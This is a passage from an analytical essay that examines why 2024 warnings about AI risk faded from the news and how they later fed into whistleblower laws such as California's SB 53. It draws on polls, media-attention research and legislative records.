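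Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody actually held Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out small models. Critics had complained that the bill might catch small developers, and supporters had promised that it would not, so this was an odd reason for a veto. The blog attributed the veto to Newsom's allies, such as Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. It concluded that opponents had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", while the safety movement was young. These claims came from anonymous supporters of the bill, and the blogger admitted not fully understanding why Conway opposed it.

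Newsom's remarks also suggest that industry mattered to him. At the same conference he said of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." In his veto message he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He told the Los Angeles Times that this was the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that some people wondered whether a governor with presidential ambitions wanted to avoid making enemies of the people profiting from AI.

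Industry opposition was therefore probably a major cause of the veto. It is harder to say whether Newsom would have signed the bill without the lobbying, because California depends on these companies and he might have protected them anyway.

### Why a veto closes a story

The bill stayed in the news until the veto on 29 September, through committee hearings, amendments, floor votes, celebrity endorsements and the approach of the governor's 30 September deadline. In the weeks before the veto, Newsom said it had "created its own weather system", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Opponents added to the publicity. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released an AI-generated rock song to call on Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down".

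After the veto, no further decision on the bill was scheduled. Overriding it required two-thirds of both houses, or 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes but the Assembly with only 48, so supporters would have needed six more Assembly members willing to defy a governor of their own party. Overrides are rare in any case. Newsom postponed further work until the next session and asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on better rules. Congress offered no alternative. Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called federal legislation "a pipe dream" because of Republican opposition.

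Signing the bill would have given reporters reasons to return to the subject without waiting for someone to resign. Developers would have had to publish safety protocols and, from 2026, redacted copies of their auditors' reports. Any lawsuit by the attorney general would also have been news.

Newsom had also signed 17 AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarking and the protection of children and workers, according to the law firm Linklaters. This let reporters present him as choosing some AI rules over others, and made it harder to accuse him of doing nothing. The vetoed bill's sponsors tried to keep attention on the issue. One of them said in a California State Senate press release that the bill had "inspired a national movement" and that they were "just getting started". They returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025.

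Nobody seems to have counted articles about AI danger before and after the veto, so it is unclear how much coverage fell. The fight over the bill may never have drawn much attention outside politics and technology. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data show no visible rise in interest in "AI regulation" that summer. Nine days after the veto, Hinton won the Nobel Prize and warned of an existential threat. That would have been an ideal occasion for a strong national movement to campaign, but there was no longer a bill for people to support.

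### Checking both accounts against the five events

If industry opposition was decisive, warnings that nobody organised against should have lasted longer than SB 1047. If advocates' overreach was decisive, measured warnings should have done better than alarming ones.

| Event | Organised opposition | Tone of the warning | Time in the general news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignations | None; Altman and Brockman thanked Leike | Called the work "inherently dangerous" | Under two weeks |
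| Exit agreements | None; OpenAI apologised | About contracts, not AI | Six days from the first report to OpenAI's release of former staff |
| Right-to-warn letter | None; companies mostly declined to argue | Extinction in one sentence, then four procedural requests | About a week |
| SB 1047 | Companies, investors, trade groups and members of Congress | Mass casualties and large-scale damage | Several months |
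| Hinton's Nobel Prize | None | "Existential threat" | Unknown, but no lasting rise in concern |

The first prediction fails because SB 1047 had by far the strongest opponents and held attention by far the longest. The legislative calendar explains part of that, but conflict also attracts coverage, and a bill that Musk supported and Pelosi opposed is easier to write about than a letter whose targets say they welcome debate. Four of the five warnings faded without anyone campaigning against them.

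Industry could have had an effect without a campaign, though. In Axios' account, companies offered a more attractive picture of AI, which they promoted through product launches all year. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Sutskever resigned. But companies were promoting AI just as hard in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the warnings spread anyway.

By 2024 the position of the companies' leaders had changed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. In 2024 OpenAI and Google lobbied against a bill on catastrophic harm. Air Street noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given Congress a stark warning about biological weapons in 2023 and was writing a 15,000-word "techno-optimist manifesto" a year later. It suggested that companies took notice once fears of extinction turned into legislation that might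 cost them money. A chief executive's warning about his own product is much more newsworthy than a former employee's, and chief executives gave fewer such warnings in 2024. This is the strongest form of the industry explanation, and it requires only that executives stopped joining in the warnings, not that they conspired against them or drowned them out.

The evidence does not support the second prediction either. The right-to-warn letter was careful and procedural, and it faded in a week. SB 1047 did not mention extinction in its definition of harm, was amended repeatedly and had majority support in polls, but it still lost. The most alarming warnings, those of 2023, had spread furthest. Axios also reported that companies had sidelined the ethicists, who did not predict an apocalypse and whose concerns had become more pressing since ChatGPT's launch. If safety advocates had lost influence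 because they exaggerated, the ethicists should have kept theirs.

Weiss-Blatt could answer that people who had heard too many predictions of doom in 2023 may have stopped listening to everyone who warned about AI in 2024, including those who were careful. Comparing the five events with one another cannot rule this out. Testing it would require a poll that asked the same people in both years how much they trusted those who warned about AI, and none of the polls on SB 1047 or on extinction did that.

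YouGov recorded a fall in concern about extinction that began before the main campaign against SB 1047, so the campaign cannot have started it. Exaggeration by advocates in 2023 could have started it, but so could a year of using chatbots that did nothing frightening. Pew's broader measure of concern stayed at about half of adults in the summer of 2024, so even if people had stopped believing the advocates, they had not become happier about AI.

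Both accounts are mainly about a few thousand people in Silicon Valley, Washington, Brussels and Sacramento. They count laws, donations and public statements but do not measure how many ordinary people heard either side's arguments. Weiss-Blatt puts the safety movement's funding at $1.6 billion, and supporters of SB 1047 point to the wealth of its opponents, but neither fact shows how the money affected public opinion. In the August poll that the Chamber promoted, 87% of likely Californian voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI recently, and only 2% had heard nothing. The pollsters did not ask whether voters had heard of SB 1047.

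## The view that attention fades when a danger is distant and other news is pressing

Public interest in a problem often falls even when the problem is no nearer to a solution and nobody has campaigned to reduce that interest. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology", and political scientists still use his account. If it applies to AI, the people who gave warnings in 2024 were addressing a public that had discovered the danger the year before and was turning to other things. This would explain why fear of extinction had been falling for about a year before Sutskever and Leike resigned, which neither OpenAI's quarrels nor the lobbying against SB 1047 can explain.

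### The issue-attention cycle

Downs argued that many problems in American public life go through the same five stages. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later study of how well the pattern holds across policy areas, lists them, and AI risk fits most of them fairly well:

1. Pre-problem stage: Experts know about the problem, but the public takes little notice. AI risk was at this stage until ChatGPT's launch.
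2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: Some dramatic event makes everybody aware of the problem, and people feel confident that they can solve it. In the spring of 2023 campaigners asked for a six-month pause, and the heads of leading AI companies agreed that the danger should be a global priority.
3. Realising the costs of significant progress: People find out that a real solution would be expensive, or would take something away from those who benefit from the problem. In 2024 companies and investors fought SB 1047 partly on these grounds.
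4. Gradual decline of public interest: Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored.
5. Post-problem stage: The problem moves into "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", as the policy scholar Matthew Cahn puts it in a summary of the theory.

Downs thought only some problems were likely to fade like this, namely those that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, arose from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and had no exciting qualities or had lost them. Excitement matters because news competes with entertainment, and editors notice when a subject stops producing fresh drama and bores the audience.

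In 2024 extinction from AI met these conditions to an extreme degree. Nobody was suffering from it, and the companies that might one day cause it made products that more and more Americans used. Several dramatic events at OpenAI drew attention, but none let ordinary people see the danger itself.

The stage about costs fits less well. Downs thought people lose interest when they learn what a solution would cost them, but SB 1047 would have placed its duties on a few very large developers, and most Californian voters supported it when pollsters described it with arguments from both sides. Boredom is a more likely reason for the decline than cost. Downs also thought a problem that has gone through the cycle usually keeps more attention than one the public has yet to discover. This fits Pew's polls, in which general unease about AI stayed high after the 2023 surge.

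*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* also reports that organisational activity on an issue peaks either at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about eight months after the extinction statement, which is roughly the delay one would expect. The delay meant the bill's supporters were asking for public backing when interest in its subject was already slipping.

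Downs's account is too flexible, since it can fit almost any outcome. If attention to AI risk had revived in June 2024, a follower of Downs could have called it a spasmodic recurrence. The theory describes the lull well, but nobody could have used it in April 2024 to predict whether a resignation in May would end it.

### What it takes to dominate the news

Researchers who study sudden bursts of coverage offer something more exact. Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave call such a burst a "media storm" and define it with numbers, which Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, apply to the front page of The New York Times. A subject counts as a storm if it meets three thresholds:

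- Coverage rises by at least 150% on the previous week, to two and a half times its earlier level.
- The subject takes up at least 20% of the front page.
- The burst lasts at least a week.

Walgrave and colleagues admit that these cut-offs are "somewhat arbitrary". They identify 112 media storms between 1996 and 2006, about ten a year, including coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina. The newspaper ran 31,034 front-page stories in that period, around 54 a week, so a subject needed roughly 11 in a week to count as a storm. Probably none of the five warnings of 2024 came close to that number.

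The 2023 extinction statement may not have set off a media storm either. A storm is very heavy coverage for a week or more, while a sustained wave can last for months at a much lower level. The lack of a storm in 2024 therefore does not distinguish that year from 2023, though it helps explain why politicians could ignore the insiders.

Walgrave and colleagues compared the front pages with 15,435 congressional hearings, month by month, across 16 domestic subjects. An additional story was followed by a larger rise in hearings on its subject if it appeared during a media storm. They think legislators get far more information than they can use, so they mostly ignore small increases in coverage. They also think that when coverage jumps, legislators realise they may have neglected something, and each hurries to act before the others do.

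This finding concerns the timing of coverage as well as its volume, so ten stories spread over the five months from May to October would have put less pressure on Congress than ten in one week. It does not prove that coverage causes hearings, since both can respond to the same event, and Walgrave and colleagues also found some influence in the opposite direction.

It is harder to say why one event sets off a media storm and a similar one does not. Boydstun and three other researchers have since addressed this question in a book, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* summarises. They name three ingredients: the event's newsworthiness, a background that makes it resonate, and enough room in the news, along with people outside journalism who pass the story on. The insiders of 2024 had some of that background, because AI was already a familiar subject, but they had no victims or pictures to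 offer and little control over how much room there was in the news.

### A measured case of crowding out

Natural disasters are a good way to measure the effect of competing news because their timing does not depend on what else is in the news. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks reported an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

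Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, made this comparison for about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. They measured how full the news was by counting the minutes that evening programmes spent on their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. Only about one disaster in ten got any coverage. An extra 2.4 minutes on the top three items cut a disaster's chance of coverage by four percentage points and its chance of American relief by three.

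They also calculated how many more deaths would offset bad timing. Each extra minute lowered the chance of relief by 0.78 percentage points, and each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the number killed raised it by 4.42 points. The fullest and emptiest periods differed by 9.77 minutes, so a disaster in the fullest period needed about 5.6 times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief (e^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442)). During the Olympic Games, the factor was about three.

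These numbers do not apply directly to 2024, because resignations differ from earthquakes and a website has more room than a half-hour broadcast. But the effect was strongest for stories that editors would run only on a quiet day, and a former employee's unease about future AI systems is probably one of them.

Another of their results is more discouraging for anyone trying to publicise a slow danger. For each person killed by a volcano, almost 39,000 had to die in a food shortage for the networks to be equally likely to cover it. Famines build up gradually and have few dramatic moments. The factor of 5.6 is about relief and the factor of 39,000 is about coverage, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the kind of danger probably matters far more than the week of the warning.

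Eisensee and Strömberg also tested for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite, with networks about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. If AI warnings work the same way, the exit agreements may have received more attention because the news came so soon after Leike's thread, and the later warnings may have received less because of the long gap over the summer.

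### What else was happening

Here are the five warnings beside some of the main news of the same days.

| Warning | General news | AI and technology news |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations, 14 May | Michael Cohen testifies at Donald Trump's criminal trial; a gunman shoots Slovakia's prime minister | OpenAI presents GPT-4o; Google holds its annual conference |
| Exit agreements, 17–23 May | Iran's president dies in a helicopter crash; a prosecutor seeks warrants for Israeli and Hamas leaders | Scarlett Johansson complains about ChatGPT's voice; Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reports its results |
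| Right-to-warn letter, 4 June | A jury has convicted Trump five days earlier; Hunter Biden, the president's son, goes on trial | Nvidia's value passes $3 trillion the next day |
| Veto of SB 1047, 29 September | Hurricane Helene devastates the south-eastern United States; Israel kills the leader of Hezbollah; Iran fires missiles at Israel | OpenAI's technology chief has just resigned; the company raises $6.6 billion |
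| Hinton's prize, 8 October | Hurricane Milton approaches Florida; the presidential election is four weeks away | Work on AI shares the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the next day |

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had the worst timing. He announced it on a Sunday, three days after Hurricane Helene came ashore and two days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, and the vice-presidential debate followed on Tuesday. The timing of Hinton's Nobel Prize was almost as bad, with a second hurricane about to hit Florida and the presidential campaign in its last month. The timing of the right-to-warn letter was moderately bad, because American journalists were still covering the first criminal conviction of a former president.

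The resignations were better timed. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, May and June were the quietest months for news, and September and November were among the busiest. The AI news that week also helped Leike in one respect, since reporters were already writing about OpenAI. Yet the resignations left the general news in under two weeks, while SB 1047 held attention all summer before ending in the worst of the five weeks. If competing news had determined how long each story lasted, the resignations would more likely have outlasted SB 1047.

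The news was no quieter in spring 2023. Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May, the day regulators seized First Republic Bank in one of the largest bank failures in American history. The extinction statement came out on the day Nvidia's value first reached $1 trillion. The next day, the House of Representatives voted on a deal to avoid a government default. The warnings spread despite this competition. Competing news probably shortened some of the stories in 2024, especially in the autumn, but it cannot be the main difference between the two years.

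Eisensee and Strömberg's count of news minutes ends in 2003, and nobody seems to have repeated it for these weeks. A count for 2023 and 2024 would settle much of this question.

### Hinton's Nobel Prize as a test of authority

Few people outside the industry had heard of Leike or Kokotajlo, which might be another reason concern faded. But if the warnings had only needed a more authoritative voice, Hinton's should have revived concern. He had helped invent the technology, left Google to talk about its dangers, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024.

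Within hours of winning the Nobel Prize, Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI in a telephone interview with the prize organization. He called the present a "bifurcation point in history", when people have a few years to work out whether they can keep control of AI. He said everybody knows what to do about climate change but companies and politicians are unwilling to do it, whereas he had no "simple recipe" for AI. He wanted governments to force big companies to spend more of their resources on safety research. He thought biologists' agreement in the 1970s to limit their own work was a good model, though harder to follow for a technology with so many uses.

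Hinton, a leading expert, may have made it harder to keep public attention on the warning by saying openly that nobody knew the solution. Downs expected people to become discouraged when a problem turns out to be difficult.

When the interviewer asked whether the prize would make a difference, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible on one point, that language models "really do understand what they're saying", which he disputed with linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky. This is relevant to the danger, since a machine that understands people could be better at outwitting them, but it was a more academic claim than the one about losing control.

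At a press conference the same day he repeated that nobody knows whether people will be able to control AI more intelligent than themselves. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on safety. University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) arranged his answers under five themes: his legacy, his collaborators, Canada's research strengths, the colleagues who had thought he was wasting his time, and believing in one's ideas. The warning appears under "legacy", after his hopes for health care and productivity. The university's president spoke about the talented newcomers the prize would attract to Canada. This emphasis is unsurprising, since the university was celebrating its own laureate.

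Hinton had a more prominent platform on 10 December, when he spoke at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* printed the three-paragraph speech. He began with the benefits of AI, then turned to the dangers he considered near. He said AI was already contributing to divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance and phishing, and might soon be used to create new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims. He ended with the "longer term existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. If companies created them for short-term profit, he said, safety would not be the top priority, and such beings were "no longer science fiction".

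Coverage of Hinton's Nobel week varied in how much attention it gave to his warning about AI. Hemmadi (2024), in *Smarter-than-human digital beings 'no longer science fiction,' Hinton says in Nobel speech*, led with the warning. BetaKit put Hinton's criticism of technology companies in its headline but opened the article with Wagner, a handshake and a bow to the king. The University of Toronto's *In photos* (2024) described a "whirlwind week" of receptions and lectures. All three accounts are Canadian, and the last comes from his own university, so they are probably more celebratory than the world's press was. In the Nobel organisation's interview of 6 December, Hinton's answer about the greatest risks of AI takes up nearly six of about sixteen minutes.

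The prize still drew attention to AI's achievements more than to Hinton's warnings. The physics committee rewarded Hinton and John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning possible. The next day the chemistry committee honoured Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, together with the biochemist David Baker, for work on proteins, much of which relied on AI. Someone who saw only the headlines would have learned that AI was behind two Nobel Prizes in two days, which sounds like very good news. The chair of the physics committee did mention a collective responsibility to use the technology safely, and Hinton told BetaKit in October that the committee had also recognised his safety advocacy, but the prize itself overshadowed both remarks.

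In YouGov's first poll after the five warnings, which closed a week before the banquet, and again in its March 2025 poll, concern about extinction was no higher than it had been before them.

This counts against the idea that the warnings needed only a famous person behind them, though it is not a clean test. Hinton's timing was bad, and he was repeating what he had said for 17 months. In May 2023 the news was that a pioneer of the field had changed his mind and quit his job. By October 2024 most people who followed AI already knew his views.

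### Why extinction may be hard to think about

The psychological version of this view places the difficulty in the subject itself. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to stop leading with extinction, give three reasons why people do not engage with it:

- Mortality avoidance: Reminders of death make people anxious and defensive. They hold more tightly to the beliefs they already have, and play down or avoid the message.
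- Exponential growth bias: People underestimate anything that keeps doubling, even when they know about this tendency. AI that speeds up its own improvement would grow in this way, so a forecast of rapid change, such as the *AI 2027* scenario that Kokotajlo published with others in 2025, feels unrealistic.
- The self-reference effect: People remember and respond to information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* are the nearest reference, and they make the idea seem like entertainment.

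Each effect comes from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure any of them among people reading about AI. They also address an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion by showing a nuclear war, an event that threatened human survival and had never happened. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it means that people can face the idea of mass death if they have something to picture, which weakens the first reason and strengthens the last.

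Their own evidence is a message test on 1,063 Americans, run on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling. They wanted to learn what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, and three sentences are little evidence for judging a theme.

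This kind of test only ranks messages against one another, so the message that comes last could still be persuasive. People could also find a message frightening even if jobs and children gave them stronger reasons to sign a petition.

A message test is also not much like a news event. Respondents read a sentence with no speaker, no story and no consequences. In May 2024 people heard that the head of a safety team had given up his job, which is a different kind of evidence from a slogan. The test took place a year after the last of the five warnings, when many respondents would have heard about the death of Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI.

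Trippenbach and colleagues regard the response to his suicide as the strongest sign of what gets people's attention. They explain it partly by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One well-reported death makes the danger feel common, whether or not it is. They also cite the self-reference effect, since a parent can imagine losing a child and almost anyone remembers feeling alone as a teenager. People in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Raine and Sewell Setzer, whose cases can be understood without knowing how a language model works.

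They are open about their aim, which was to find the messages that would mobilise voters. Three of them work for organisations that want stronger AI policy, and the fourth works for a campaigning agency. That does not make the ranking wrong, and because they accept that extinction is a real risk, they had no obvious motive to make it rank low. But their evidence is better at showing what campaigners should say than at explaining why the 2024 warnings faded.

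### Likely but not important

The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

The 25% in the title are the voters who expected AI to destroy humanity but did not treat it as an important issue. If that means they left it out of their top two issues, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and included AI, or roughly one in 14 of the 27% who expected extinction. Among all voters, about one in 17 included it. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but expecting AI to destroy humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

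Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this. Jain compared the situation to abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans, which became clear only when the Supreme Court ended it. As a smaller example, voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI was already most present.

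The survey came two years after the right-to-warn letter, when AI was far more capable and much more widely discussed, so the 6% figure was probably no higher in 2024, though no one asked the same question then. People also sometimes tell pollsters that a dramatic outcome is likely without having thought much about it, and someone who really expected extinction might be expected to rank it above the price of food. The poll does not show whether respondents sincerely believed in a danger that felt remote or answered without much thought.

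### The same distant danger in 2023

The most serious objection to blaming distance is that extinction was just as remote in the spring of 2023, when it was on the cover of Time, so distance cannot explain why attention differed between 2023 and 2024. Vicsek and colleagues counted a jump in newspaper coverage of AI in 2023, which suggests that the attention that year was real.

Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that even the 2023 surge did not mobilise the public. They accept that the extinction statement captured attention better than anything else campaigners had tried, but see little evidence that it made people more interested in regulating AI. That reply explains why so few voters have ever made AI risk a priority, but not why news organisations that covered extinction heavily in 2023 covered it less a year later.

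Downs explains the timing better, because the public can only discover a problem once. In 2023 the claim that AI might kill everyone was new to most people, as was the fact that the technology's makers agreed with it. By 2024 neither was new. On this reading, concern was weakly held because the danger was distant, and it began to fade once the novelty was gone.

Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that people shut out talk of extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe without making them less worried about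 present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

Those headlines made participants more worried, which would be unlikely if thoughts of death made most people reject the message. This suggests that a reader who saw "extinction" in a headline about the right-to-warn letter may well have become a little more worried. But participants in all three experiments remained much more worried about bias and lost jobs than about a future disaster. The researchers also showed them the headlines, whereas in June 2024 a reader had to come across the letter among stories about Trump's conviction, and few news organisations were still writing about it a week later.

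## The view that the warnings took effect later and outside the headlines

Most news organisations had stopped covering the right-to-warn letter by the middle of June 2024, but senators cited it to OpenAI that August, and experts advising California's governor cited it the following year. In September 2025 the governor signed a law that protects some AI whistleblowers. On this view, the 2024 warnings should be judged by whether anyone gave the signatories the protection they had asked for, rather than by polls and search data.

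A law passed after the letter was not necessarily passed because of it. In the table, "documented" means that a later text cites the 2024 event, and "plausible" means that the people, arguments or timing fit but no text connects them to the event.

| Later development | Connection with 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's whistleblower section grows, June 2024 | Shortly after the letter and the reports on exit agreements | Plausible |
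| Complaint to the securities regulator, July 2024 | Concerns OpenAI's agreements | Documented |
| OpenAI revises its staff documents, July 2024 | OpenAI described the changes to senators who had questioned it | Documented |
| Letters from Grassley, and from Warren and Trahan, August 2024 | Cite the letter or Leike, and the agreements | Documented |
| Senate testimony, September 2024 | A signatory testified | Plausible |
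| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Its lead author had refused OpenAI's terms | Plausible |
| Federal whistleblower bill, May 2025 | Its sponsor objected to such agreements | Documented for the agreements, plausible for the letter |
| California's expert report, June 2025 | Cites the letter; Newsom commissioned it after the veto | Documented |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Builds on the expert report | Documented for the veto, indirect for the letter |
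| Scott Wiener runs for Congress, October 2025 | He wrote SB 1047 | Merely later in time |

### The complaint and the letters to OpenAI

On 1 July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, about a complaint they had filed there. They argued that OpenAI's agreements broke a federal rule against obstructing people who want to report violations to the SEC. A letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) lists their four charges:

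- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The complaint recast a contract dispute as a possible breach of federal law. The whistleblowers answered Altman's apology by writing that "enforcement action is critical" even if OpenAI was reforming. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since, so the complaint's main visible effect was to draw interest from members of Congress.

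Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent his own letter on 1 August, citing the SEC complaint, the right-to-warn letter and two Washington Post articles (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had given it. Any such request would have shown that staff thought they needed permission.

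A week later Warren, a Democratic senator, and Representative Lori Trahan sent a longer letter that quoted Leike on "shiny products". They asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone for using it. They also noted that Microsoft had admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in the tests in India, after denying it in June.

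These letters are the clearest consequence of the warnings, because the members of Congress who sent them wrote within ten weeks of the right-to-warn letter and said what had prompted them. But OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

On 17 September Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman. Saunders said that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Critics had found this kind of specific allegation missing in June, but it does not seem to have revived the story. Signing the letter probably helped Saunders get invited, though the Senate had been questioning people from the AI industry since the spring of 2023.

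### What the companies changed

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the five senators on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan's summary, he said OpenAI had followed its May release from the non-disparagement terms with a further notice and updated documents in July. The staff handbook now expressly prohibited retaliation and stated that employees could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted.

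Kwon also mentioned the anonymous hotline, but OpenAI had introduced it in March 2024, two months before Sutskever and Leike resigned, so it cannot have been a response to the events of May or June.

The pressure affected at least one other company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since June. He said Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements.

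These changes came sooner than any law and covered people who had never signed a letter. But they mostly concerned criticism of the company and reports to government, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still limited what employees could tell journalists.

### The federal bill

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), sponsored by Grassley, is dated 15 May 2025, a year and a day after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal employees have had this protection for decades, while private-sector workers generally have to report specific kinds of wrongdoing. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*,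 AI workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

Grassley and Brian Schatz, two of the six senators behind the bill, had written to OpenAI in the summer of 2024. Schatz, a Democrat, had signed the letter of 22 July. When Grassley introduced the bill, his office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements" discouraged people from going to the government. Grassley had made the same complaint to Altman nine months earlier.

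The exit agreements may also have widened the bill's support. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the AI and law research institute LawAI, notes that some people had seen whistleblower laws as a Democratic, pro-labour cause, and that the OpenAI controversy seems to have interested conservatives as well. MeriTalk lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, which fits this account. But growing conservative distrust of big technology companies, which LawAI also mentions, could explain the Republican sponsors too.

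Congress has been slow to act on the bill. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter recorded no further action by 5 June 2026. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A month later *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

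### From the veto to SB 53

California moved faster. In June 2024 an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and legislators added them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that the recommendation came shortly after the right-to-warn letter and the reports about OpenAI's exit agreements. Newsom vetoed the bill, including those protections, in September.

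Li was one of three leaders of the expert group that Newsom commissioned after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group wrote, begins its discussion of whistleblowers with the right-to-warn letter. The group observed that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and not break any law, the problem Hilton had described in June 2024. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. But in a footnote they said they had deliberately not examined how whistleblower protection interacts with non-disclosure agreements, the signatories' main grievance.

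Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower than SB 1047. It required the largest developers to be open about their safety practices but did not prescribe them. In July 2025 staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill sought to implement the experts' recommendations, and quoted the passage about conduct that is risky but legal. The documents therefore link the letter to the experts' report, and the report to the official analysis of the bill.

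That trail exaggerates the report's role, because Wiener had put whistleblower protections into SB 53 by March 2025, three months before the experts published their final version. At that stage the bill contained little else besides a plan for a public computing cluster. Its sponsors repeated the signatories' argument about dangerous but legal conduct to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) without crediting them. But in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, published in Time, Booth (2025) described the protections as a response to concerns raised by employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

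Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) records. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who can report what:

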